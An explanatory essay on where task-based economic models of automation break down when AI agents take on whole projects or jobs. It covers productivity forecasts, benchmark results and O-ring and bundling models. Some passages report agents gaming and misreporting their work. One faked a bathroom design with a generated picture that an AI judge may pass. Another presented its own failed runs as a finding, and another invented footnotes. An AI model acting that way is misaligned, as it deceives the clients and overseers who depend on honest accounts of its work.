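# Where task-based economic models break when AI performs entire jobs

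## What is a task-based model of automation?

A task-based model of automation is an economic model that treats production as a list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. A task is a unit of work, such as welding a car door or checking an invoice. A job is a set of tasks that an employer hires one worker to do. In these models, automation happens when a task passes from people to capital, which means machines, software and other equipment. Economists use these models to work out how a new technology affects output, wages and the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers.

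Economists developed this approach in the early 2000s to understand computers in offices and factories. Researchers later applied it to industrial robots and, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, to AI. It fits AI agents less well. An agent is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and tools, and delivers finished work, so it may take over a long series of tasks at once, or a whole job. Whether the model still gives sound answers in that case depends on a few choices economists made when they built it.

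### Why economists moved from jobs to tasks

The older way to study technology and wages relied on an aggregate production function, a single formula that relates an economy's output to its total labour and capital. New technology entered as a multiplier that made one of these inputs more productive everywhere. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) explains why this approach became hard to defend. In the standard versions of the approach, a technology that favours skilled workers widens the wage gap but also raises the real wages of unskilled workers. In the United States, however, the real wages of less-educated workers have stagnated or fallen over several decades. The simplest formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, also gives workers a constant share of income whatever happens to technology, as *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) notes, so it could not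 account for the fall in the labour share in many advanced economies since the 1980s.

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers carry out "routine" tasks, which a programmer can reduce to explicit rules, such as doing bookkeeping calculations or moving a windshield into place on an assembly line. Computers therefore replace people in routine tasks and make people more valuable in the problem-solving and communication that remain. To test this, they matched a US government catalogue of job requirements to census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s onwards, American workers spent less of their effort on routine tasks, and the change was largest in the industries that computerised fastest. The model could explain 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half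 of that 60% came from changes within occupations, which is a strong reason to study tasks and not just job titles.

The line between routine and nonroutine work has not lasted. The paper classed driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as nonroutine, but machines now do both, because systems that learn from examples do not need a programmer to write down the rules. But later versions of the model do not depend on where the line falls. In 2011, Acemoglu and Autor replaced the two or three categories with a continuous range of tasks, any of which technology could transfer from workers to machines. In 2018, Acemoglu and Restrepo added the creation of new tasks for people. Most current work builds on that model.

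### How the model works

A task-based model starts with a list of tasks. A simple list for an insurance office might have two tasks, entering claim forms into a database and deciding which claims to pay. Real applications list hundreds or thousands of tasks but work the same way.

Within each task, people and machines are perfect substitutes. The amount of a task that gets done is simply the sum of what the machines do and what the workers do:

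amount of task done = (machine productivity × machines) + (worker productivity × workers)

The assumption that a machine fully replaces a person applies only to narrow tasks, so it is less extreme than it sounds. In *Automation*, a review of this literature, Restrepo (2023) gives the example of a welding robot, which fully replaces a person at welding car parts and at nothing else. Restrepo also concedes that the assumption fits badly when some customers prefer to deal with a human being, because a machine's version of the service is then a different product.

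Each task goes to workers or machines, whichever can do it more cheaply. If a clerk earns $30 an hour and enters 20 forms an hour, each form costs $1.50, so software that enters a form for 50 cents gets the task. If no machine can decide claims, machine productivity in that task is zero and the task stays with people at any wage. The assignment also depends on wages. If displaced clerks accept lower pay, they become the cheaper choice for some tasks that other workers used to do, which puts downward pressure on those workers' wages. Acemoglu and colleagues call these changes ripple effects.

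What remains is to combine the tasks into output. Most models use a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. For two tasks of equal weight, done in amounts A and B, output Y is:

Y = [ ½·A^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·B^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

The Greek letter σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below one, every task is essential. Let the office start with A and B both equal to one, so that output is also one, and let AI then multiply the number of forms entered while the number of decisions stays where it was. The results differ enormously with σ:

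| σ | Output with 10 times the form entry | Output with 100 times the form entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tasks needed in fixed proportion) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30.3 |

With σ at 0.5, more form entry can at most double the office's output, because claims pile up waiting for the people who decide them. Deciding claims is then a weak link, or bottleneck, which is an essential task that limits total output however good the other tasks become. If the office retrains its clerks and the number of decisions doubles, the maximum output rises from two to four times the original level. With σ at 2, abundant form entry can largely replace decisions. That is hard to picture in an insurance office, which shows why economists usually choose a lower value. Autor, Levy and Murnane set σ at 1, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume that it lies between 0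 and 1.

The ease of replacing workers with machines across a whole firm is at least as high as σ, and usually higher, because a firm can respond to rising wages in two ways. It can use more of the tasks that machines already do, and it can give machines a few tasks that workers had been doing only slightly more cheaply.

### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

When a machine becomes able to do a task that only people could do before, and does it more cheaply, workers lose the task. Economists call this the displacement effect. There is also a productivity effect, because the cheaper task raises total output, which increases demand for everything else, including the remaining human work.

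The wage equation in *Tasks at work* shows how the two compete. Leaving out a term for workers' general efficiency, a group's wage is:

wage = (Y / L)^(1/σ) × Γ^(1/σ)

Here L is the number of workers in the group and Γ (gamma) is the group's task share, roughly the weight in production of the tasks its members do. Automation raises output, Y, and lowers Γ. If the number of workers stays the same, the wage rises only when output grows by a larger percentage than the task share shrinks. For example, if a group loses 10% of its task share while output rises by 2%, and σ is 0.5, the group's wage falls by about 16% before anyone moves to other work.

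The effect of automation on growth therefore depends heavily on the size of the cost saving. A machine that is barely cheaper than the person it replaces causes just as much displacement as a much cheaper one, but almost no growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo coined the phrase "so-so" technologies for such cases. Restrepo shows that the labour share falls in firms that automate, whether σ is above or below one. Whether it falls across the whole economy is harder to establish, since automation can also raise wages generally and move business between industries.

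A third force counteracts displacement. New technology has often created new tasks, from computer-assisted design to software integration, that people were the first to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect, and in their model it always raises both the demand for labour and the labour share. If new tasks arrive quickly enough to offset the lost ones, an economy can automate indefinitely without shrinking the role of workers. Their breakdown of US industry data suggests that new tasks now offset lost ones less fully than before. They attribute slower employment growth over three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, as well as weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

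There is good evidence that automation and new tasks affect wages. Acemoglu and colleagues divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, gender, race and birthplace, and followed them from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wage fell by 12% and its hours worked per person by 8.2%, relative to other groups. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wage rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. Together, automation and new tasks account for 67% to 84% of the change in wage differences between groups. These changes are relative, however, and come from a period when machines typically took over only some of a worker's tasks.

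### From theory to measurement

To apply the model to AI, a researcher needs a list of tasks. The usual source is O*NET, a public US Department of Labor database that describes around 900 occupations and lists the tasks in each. The entry for accountants, for instance, includes preparing financial reports and examining records for accuracy. The database holds nearly 20,000 of these task statements.

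Eloundou and co-authors, some of them researchers at OpenAI, used this list to measure how much work AI could affect. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 judged whether a large language model, alone or with software built around it, could at least halve the time each task takes without loss of quality. A job's exposure is the share of its tasks that meet this threshold. Weighting each occupation's exposure by its total wages gives a figure for the whole economy.

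A high exposure score can mean that AI will replace the worker or that it will make the worker faster, and the scoring method does not separate the two. The scores also don't indicate when either effect will occur. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared many such measures and found that they tend to rank well-paid occupations as more exposed. They object that the measures capture technical feasibility but ignore the economic, legal and social conditions that determine whether and how fast a firm adopts the technology. They think it is still unclear whether exposure is good or bad for workers.

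### Acemoglu's forecast

The best-known use of all this machinery is a forecast by Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It estimates the effect of AI over ten years on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output growth that more labour or more capital does not explain. The method rests on Hulten's theorem, an accounting result with a simple intuition. If a task makes up 5% of an economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, total costs fall by 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, and productivity rises by about the same amount. In general:

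TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving in those tasks

Acemoglu estimates the first term, the share of tasks affected, from two studies. Using the exposure scores of Eloundou and co-authors, weighted by wages, he finds that AI could affect 20% of US labour tasks. A study of computer vision by Svanberg and co-authors found that AI would pay for itself in only 23% of exposed tasks, and Acemoglu applies that figure to all exposed tasks. The share of tasks affected is therefore 0.20 × 0.23, or about 4.6%.

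To estimate the cost saving, he averages the results of two experiments, one on professional writing with ChatGPT and one on customer-service staff with an AI assistant, and gets a 27% saving in labour costs. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so he adjusts for the labour share in each industry, which brings the overall saving down to 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

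Acemoglu thinks even this is probably too high, because the experiments covered work that is easy for AI to learn, with clear measures of success. He classes at most 73% of exposed tasks as easy and assumes that AI saves only a quarter as much in the rest. This lowers the average saving by a fifth and the TFP gain to 0.53%. GDP grows somewhat more than TFP, by 0.93% to 1.16% in the main estimate, because firms invest in new equipment. An April 2024 draft, which Marginal Revolution discussed in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), put the two TFP figures at 0.71% and 0.55%, and both versions still circulate. His view has changed little since. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an estimate of roughly 0.55% over the next decade.

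Acemoglu's estimate depends heavily on what it omits. He leaves out AI's possible effects on scientific research because he thinks large advances of this sort are unlikely within ten years. His central figure also excludes new tasks, a category in which he includes any gains from reorganising production. Both experiments measured people working with an AI assistant, and neither tested a system that does the job alone. Acemoglu is sceptical of that prospect, and the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative quotes him describing the marketing of agents as replacements for humans as "a losing proposition".

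### Aghion and Bunel's reply

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, accept the formula but dispute the inputs. Their preferred values give a gain of 6.8% over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
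| Labour share in exposed work | 0.53 | 0.57 | 1.1 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Aghion and Bunel's case is strongest on the second row. The 23% figure describes what was profitable at the computing costs of the time, and holding it constant for a decade means assuming that AI will not get cheaper. If costs fall by 22% a year, as one estimate of the recent trend suggests, the profitable share reaches about half within ten years. If they fall by 50% a year, it reaches about 80%. Aghion and Bunel add that computer vision had been improving more slowly than language systems, which makes it a conservative basis for estimates about the rest of AI.

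The first row contributes most to the gap and is also the least reliable. The 60% comes from a study that scored occupations by the abilities they require, while the 20% comes from one that scored individual tasks, so much of the threefold difference comes from what the two studies count. Another task-level study that Aghion and Bunel cite estimates exposure in advanced countries at 18.5%, close to Acemoglu's number. In the third row, Aghion and Bunel add back an experiment in which programmers using AI worked 56% faster. Acemoglu had left it out of his main estimate because its gains seemed less likely to apply broadly.

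Aghion and Bunel vary each input across the range they consider plausible and get between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year, with a central estimate of 0.68. They also use a method that doesn't involve tasks. If AI matches the boost that electricity gave Europe in the 1920s, productivity growth rises by 1.3 points a year, and if it matches the American computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, it rises by 0.8 points. Their central estimate is close to these figures, which is only mildly reassuring because the plausible inputs produce such a wide range of estimates that a match is easy to find.

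### What the model takes for granted

Both sides of this exchange use the same formula, but Restrepo notes that the model's standard results are approximations, valid when the newly automated tasks are a small part of the total. In the extreme case of Aghion and Bunel's version, AI can do every task, is always worth using, and saves the entire labour cost. The formula then gives 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.57, a productivity gain of 57%. But a producer whose costs have fallen by 57% can make 2.3 times as much for the same money, a gain of 133%. The formula therefore misses more than half of the effect, even if the model behind it still applies.

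That model rests on four further assumptions, which are reasonable for a welding robot but harder to justify for a machine that does a whole job.

Task-based models can add new tasks, but they keep the definitions of existing tasks fixed however the work is done. O*NET's entries describe work as people have divided it up. An AI agent that produces a finished report may skip several tasks in an analyst's job description and do others that nobody has written down.

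Task-based models assume that tasks are independent, so a machine's productivity in one task does not depend on how the others are done. It makes no difference whether a person or a machine does the neighbouring task, or whether the same worker does both and learns from one how to do the other. For this reason, some economists prefer "O-ring" models, in which a mistake in any step can ruin the whole product.

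**In the model, the order of tasks and the coordination between them do not matter.** The CES formula is a sum, so reordering its terms does not change the result. It also has no term for the time a person spends explaining a task to a machine, checking the output or passing it on to the next person. Autor and colleagues were aware of this limitation. They noted in a footnote to their 2003 paper that focusing on tasks within given jobs overlooks changes in how firms organise production, which they expected to reinforce the shifts they had found.

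**People always have some tasks left.** Economists usually state this assumption explicitly. Acemoglu and colleagues require that every group of workers have some tasks that neither machines nor any other group can do. This condition guarantees that technology never makes a group wholly redundant, and it keeps output finite by ruling out an economy in which capital does everything. As a result, this version of the model cannot describe full automation, when machines can do every economically valuable task, or determine what would happen to wages then.

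## How close is AI to doing whole jobs?

AI systems can now do many separate pieces of office work about as well as professionals. In November 2026 the best of them completed about 41% of a set of real freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept. The evidence that an AI system can hold down a job is much thinner. People often run these findings together, because "doing a job" can mean any of four things:

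- **Doing a task:** producing one piece of work, such as a price quote, from complete instructions.
- **Finishing a project:** taking a client's brief through many steps to a final product.
- **Filling a role:** doing everything an employer expects of one worker for months, including working out what needs doing.
- **Running a workflow of its own design:** dividing up the work in a new way instead of following the steps people use.

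These differences affect how well task-based economic models apply. The standard model can describe a system that does single tasks without modification. A system that completes whole projects makes the assumption that tasks are independent less plausible, since the parts of a project have to fit together. A system that fills a role leaves no tasks for the worker it replaces, and one that designs its own workflow may never perform the tasks economists have listed.

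### Single tasks

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares three benchmarks, or standard tests, of digital work other than coding. OpenAI's GDPval and Mercor's APEX-Agents consist of tasks, while the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of whole projects.

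| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 240 projects, mostly with visual or audio output |
| Origin | Experts devised them | Experts devised them | Freelancers had already done most of them for pay |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
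| Material supplied | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files as well | Only what the project needs |
| Judge | Experts, who compare AI and human work | An AI model with a checklist | Experts, who compare AI and human work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

One GDPval task is to prepare a quote for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer, using a spreadsheet of prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% on GDPval because experts preferred its work to the professional's on 60% of tasks and rated them equal on another 14%. A typical APEX-Agents task is to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under EU law, with another client's files mixed in with the relevant ones.

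The APEX-Agents tasks take people less time than the GDPval tasks, yet AI did much worse on them, probably partly because of the clutter. The test's makers also used language models to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham suspect that having to manage 79 separate tools held the agents back. GDPval is biased in the other direction, because about 5% of its tasks ask for an analysis as of a past date, and a model with web access can look up what happened next. The gap between 74% and 30% is therefore weak evidence about which professions are easier to automate.

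The February scores are also already out of date. The best result on the Remote Labor Index has since risen about tenfold, and scores on the other two tests have probably risen too. On a separate test of business automation, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% in November, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

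AI seems to have improved fairly evenly on written tasks. A 2026 study of more than 11,000 text tasks found broad, gradual gains. AI's performance on whole projects has risen more steeply.

### Whole projects

To build the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They added some projects from elsewhere and kept 240. Each comes with a brief, the input files and the professional's finished product. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn in 3D with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

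An agent receives a project's brief and files and has to deliver the product. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The evaluators agree about 94% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Two of the researchers' decisions bear directly on the task model. They considered sorting the projects with O*NET but found that Upwork's own categories suited freelance work better. They also tried grading each project against a detailed checklist, but stopped because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. Clients pay partly for qualities of the whole product that don't belong to any single task.

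The first results, in October 2025, were close to zero. The best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. In an analysis of the failures, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* attributes 45.6% to poor quality and 35.7% to incomplete work, such as truncated videos, with some projects failing in more than one way. Scores have since risen quickly:

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
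|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about 99 |

Early reports put Fable 5 at 16.1%, but evaluators had covered only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The November figure comes from Anthropic's own comparison, which Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. That comparison also puts Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

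Such a steep rise is compatible with gradual progress on tasks. Suppose a project has ten parts, all of which must be acceptable, and an agent has the same independent chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 80%, the agent completes 11% of projects. Raising it to 90% more than triples the completion rate, to 35%.

#### Budgets and set-up

The increase came partly from giving the agents more time, more money and better tools. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, a one-hour time limit and little of the software the work required. For the summer results, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics chip where a project needed one. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of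 text. The researchers also added a second agent that acted as a demanding client, inspecting each product and sending it back for revision until it approved the work or the money ran out.

The models themselves also improved. Claude Opus 4.5 had much more time and better software than the first agents but completed only about 4% of the projects. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 later worked in the same set-up except for the budget, and Fable 5 completed almost twice as many.

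A client who uses an agent also pays for its failed attempts. If Fable 5 used its full $150 budget on every project, a client would spend about $950 for each acceptable result, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer. At Fable 5.2's 41.3% success rate, the same spending per attempt would come to about $363 for each acceptable result, well below the average freelancer price but above the median of $200. These figures are upper limits on spending on the agent, since many attempts finish under budget, but they leave out the time someone spends checking the work. The index's own measure of cost savings ignores money spent on failed attempts, so it makes agents look cheaper than they would be for a client who can't tell in advance which projects will succeed.

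#### Why human judges are still necessary

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that inspected the project files. The researchers adjusted it until its pass rate for four earlier systems matched the human judges' rate of about 3%, then tested it on two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so such a judge can help track progress but cannot establish how much work AI completes.

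For example, one brief asked GPT-5.5 for pictures of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a crude, malformed model and then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture. Anyone who opens the 3D file can see the problem, but an AI judge may miss it because operating professional software is one of the things AI agents do worst.

The summer results also undermine the common practice of forecasting automation by extrapolating from the length of tasks AI can complete. That approach works reasonably well for coding, but on the Remote Labor Index, success rates did not fall as projects got longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly. Forecasters therefore can't assume that AI will take over short projects before long ones.

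### From projects to a role

Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores on these three benchmarks would not show that AI had automated a profession. In the benchmarks, an agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one product. An employee has to find out what a client wants, ask questions, respond to changes, and keep a company's policies and strategy in mind. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve working directly with a client. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that professionals delegate more work to AI and spend more time planning and checking, as programmers already do.

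The argument is strongest for salaried jobs. Freelancers often work from a brief with little other context, as Brand and Burnham acknowledge, so a finished project is close to what they sell. An agent that completes 41% of such projects could take much of their business even if it couldn't do anyone's whole job.

Epoch AI has also tested AI on its own staff's work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), published in February, the researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks from his workplace and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each attempt:

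- **Rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model.** Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed greatly from those of the real model.
- **Writing a newsletter article from survey data.** Claude Opus 4.5 left out some of the survey questions and made claims without support. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, Ho still preferred to start again from scratch.
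- **Publishing a finished article online.** This takes Ho about two hours of tedious copying. Claude struggled to copy the text at all. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

Ho gave AI an even chance of managing the website by late 2027, the publishing by mid-2028 and the article by late 2028 or early 2029. He doesn't expect to lose his job even once AI can do all three. If AI could write better questions for Epoch's podcast, for instance, the hard part of an interview would become asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. Ho warns that people will tend to expect automation too soon if they reduce a job to one activity and predict when AI will master it.

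Epoch later turned this experiment into a regular test covering five kinds of work, including graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. But a manager would have rejected every product or sent it back for revision. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then wrongly presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

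Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models, and none of the six met the standard for employees. Epoch is one small organisation with exacting standards, so its results may not apply to other employers. But its tasks require an agent to gather context that a freelance brief largely supplies, which may explain why a model that completes two-fifths of freelance projects still doesn't meet Epoch's standard.

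Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test. Epoch now partly automates the task, which is the kind of change the standard task model describes.

None of these tests keeps an agent in a role for months, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether it could fill one. Acemoglu's view that selling agents as replacements for people is a losing proposition concerns whole roles, so the Remote Labor Index, which tests projects, does not refute it. The index poses more of a problem for his ten-year forecast, which assumes savings of 27% of labour costs, because an agent that delivers a finished project alone may save much more.

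### Workflows that AI designs

On a small scale, agents already choose their own way of working. The Remote Labor Index prescribes no steps, and evaluators look only at the product. GPT-5.5 made its bathroom picture through a workflow that no architect would have chosen, with no link between the model and the picture. However, it was the researchers who introduced the arrangement that improved results, in which one agent criticises another's work, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output.

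AI has also completed larger projects in software and mathematics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Hinchcliffe says roughly 1,000 agents were involved. An engineer at the software company Datadog, whom Franzen quotes, compared Fable 5.2 to an incident commander that sends faster models to collect information while it coordinates the work. An engineer at another company, Vercel, said he had finished projects in a few days that his team had spent weeks on with other models.

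These cases show that AI can coordinate work on a scale far beyond one person's job. How far AI designed the workflows itself depends on how much of the division of labour the agents chose and how much the engineers set up in advance. Anthropic selected the engineers' accounts for its launch, and we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts failed. Formal mathematics is also an especially favourable setting because a computer can reject a faulty step at once, whereas someone had to open the 3D file to discover that the bathroom was a fake.

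## Why can't a job's fate be read from its exposed tasks?

An exposure score measures the share of a job's tasks that AI can do. If AI can do three of a worker's four equally important tasks, the score is 75%. Unless the tasks are independent, the score doesn't imply that three-quarters of the job will disappear. A lawyer who no longer has to review documents might spend the time on strategy and become more valuable, or might not have enough work left to justify a salary. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, therefore treats exposure as a starting point. Exposure shows where AI could apply, but a forecast also has to explain how the remaining tasks fit together and who can do them.

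### O-ring production

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in which the qualities of all the tasks multiply:

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the quality of one task, which we can think of as the chance of getting it right. Kremer named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. As in the earlier ten-part project, a small difference in skill at each step becomes a large difference in output.

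Multiplication also means that the value of improving one task depends on all the others. Suppose a product takes ten steps. If nine together succeed 90% of the time, raising the tenth from 50% to 60% adds nine percentage points to the overall success rate, but only five if the nine succeed half the time. Autor applied this idea to automation in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes at length. When a machine makes some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

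### Moving time to the remaining tasks

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker with a limited amount of time. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the details. The worker has h hours to divide among n tasks, and an hour on any task adds the same amount, a, to its quality. An employer can instead rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality θ (theta), for a rent of r per task. With k tasks automated, the worker divides the same hours among the n − k tasks that are left, so that:

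output = θᵏ × (a·h / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a job has four tasks, the worker has one unit of time, and each task's quality equals the time spent on it. The worker splits the time equally, so each task has a quality of 0.25. The machine's quality is also 0.25.

| Tasks automated | Worker's time on each remaining task | Output | Compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/256 | 1.0 |
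| 1 | 1/3 | 1/108 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/64 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/64 | 4.0 |
| 4 | no worker | 1/256 | 1.0 |

The machine is no better than the worker was, so the whole gain comes from what Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism: the worker does fewer things and does them better. The first machine would raise output even if its quality were only 0.11, less than half the worker's original quality. Automating the third task adds nothing, because a worker with two tasks left already does each at a quality of 0.5, and replacing one with a machine at 0.25 cancels the benefit of focusing on the other. Automating the fourth task cuts output by three-quarters and removes the worker. An exposure index would rise steadily from 0% to 100% through this sequence, without showing that the first step raises output and the last cuts it.

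The size of these gains depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that quality rises in proportion to time, so a worker who spends four times as long on a task does it four times as well. If quality rose only with the square root of time, and the machine again matched the worker's original quality, the first machine would raise output by 54% instead of 137%. The second is that workers can move their time freely between tasks. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) notes that most models assume this, and that very few treat such moves as possible but costly. A receptionist who no longer has to type letters, for example, can't spend the spare hour answering more calls if no more come in. If the worker in the example could not move any time, a machine that only matched the worker's old quality would add nothing.

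### Why firms automate several tasks at once

In the standard task model, a firm decides whether to automate each task separately, by comparing the cost of a machine with the cost of a worker. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task changes the gain from automating the next, so the firm has to consider the tasks together.

Suppose the original output of the four-task job is worth $100, and a machine of quality 0.25 rents for $140 per task. Automating one task brings in an extra $137, which is less than the rent. Automating two brings in an extra $300 and costs $280, so the firm should automate two tasks or none. If the machine's quality were 0.24, automating two would not pay either. A small improvement in quality therefore takes the firm from no automation to automating half the job.

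This matters for forecasting adoption from current use. A firm that has automated nothing may be far from automating any task or close to automating several together, and its behaviour so far looks the same in both cases.

Imas adds that firms have a stronger incentive to automate a job's last remaining task. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. If nineteen other tasks still need a person, the firm makes the worker more productive but keeps paying the salary. If it is the only task left, the firm saves the whole salary. Employers therefore have the strongest reason to automate jobs with few tasks. Imas worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mainly driving, than about management consultants, who have higher exposure scores but also analyse data, coordinate teams and persuade clients. Driving could be counted as one task or twenty, depending on how finely the work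 is divided, but the employer's incentive is the same if one investment can replace all of it.

### Higher pay, but not necessarily more jobs

Before automation, the worker in the example can earn at most $100, the value of everything the job produces. If machines become almost free, the firm produces $400 worth of output with the worker and $100 without. The worker then adds $300, so the most an employer would pay triples. Actual pay may rise by less if many other people could do the remaining tasks.

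Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way. Their reasoning supports that conclusion about demand for each worker's time, but the number of jobs also depends on how much customers buy. Imas describes a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker can then make ten, and customers buy no more than before, the firm needs only one worker. If the lower price raises sales more than tenfold, the firm hires more workers. Partial automation can therefore raise the pay of the workers who stay while reducing how many the firm employs.

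### Jobs that are cheap or costly to split

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, an employer can automate any task, and the only effect on the rest of the job is to free the worker's time. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, study jobs whose tasks are costly to separate. In their model, a job has two tasks. AI can either assist a person who does both or do one alone while a person does the other. The employer's choice depends on the cost of splitting the tasks.

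A job is a weak bundle when its tasks are easy to separate. AI takes over one task, and the human job shrinks to what remains. Suppose an adviser sees ten clients a day and spends half of each appointment looking up rules and half talking to the client. If software looks up the rules, the adviser can see twenty. The firm then needs fewer advisers unless the number of clients doubles, which is why Garicano and colleagues find that workers lose out when demand responds too weakly to lower prices.

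When splitting a job is expensive, the job is a strong bundle. AI improves the work, but a person still sells the whole service and keeps a larger share of what the customer pays. This protects the worker's role but doesn't guarantee the number of positions, because a person who works faster with AI needs more customers to stay busy.

Garicano, in *The task is not the job*, describes where the cost of splitting comes from:

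- **Shared context.** A routine call about a software bug may turn out to involve a more delicate problem with the customer's account. If AI handles the easy part and a person the hard part, someone has to notice the change and explain the case again. A senior manager at a Chinese customer-service firm, which had used its own AI model for two years, told Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu that constant switching between AI and staff would cost too much.
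- **Learning across tasks.** A radiologist who has talked to the patient and read the clinical record interprets a scan better than one who sees only the image.
- **Liability.** When AI drafts a document and a person signs it, it can be hard to establish who caused a mistake. Banks, regulators and clients want someone to hold responsible for the whole.

Learning across tasks can reverse the pattern in the four-task example, where the first machines brought the largest gains. In the model of *Workflows and Automation*, automating the first few tasks in a closely related group raises output little or not at all, because workers still do some of those tasks themselves to stay good at the others. Automating the rest of the group has a larger effect, because workers no longer need the practice. A firm that sees no benefit from its first AI tools might therefore still gain a lot from a system that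 covers the whole group.

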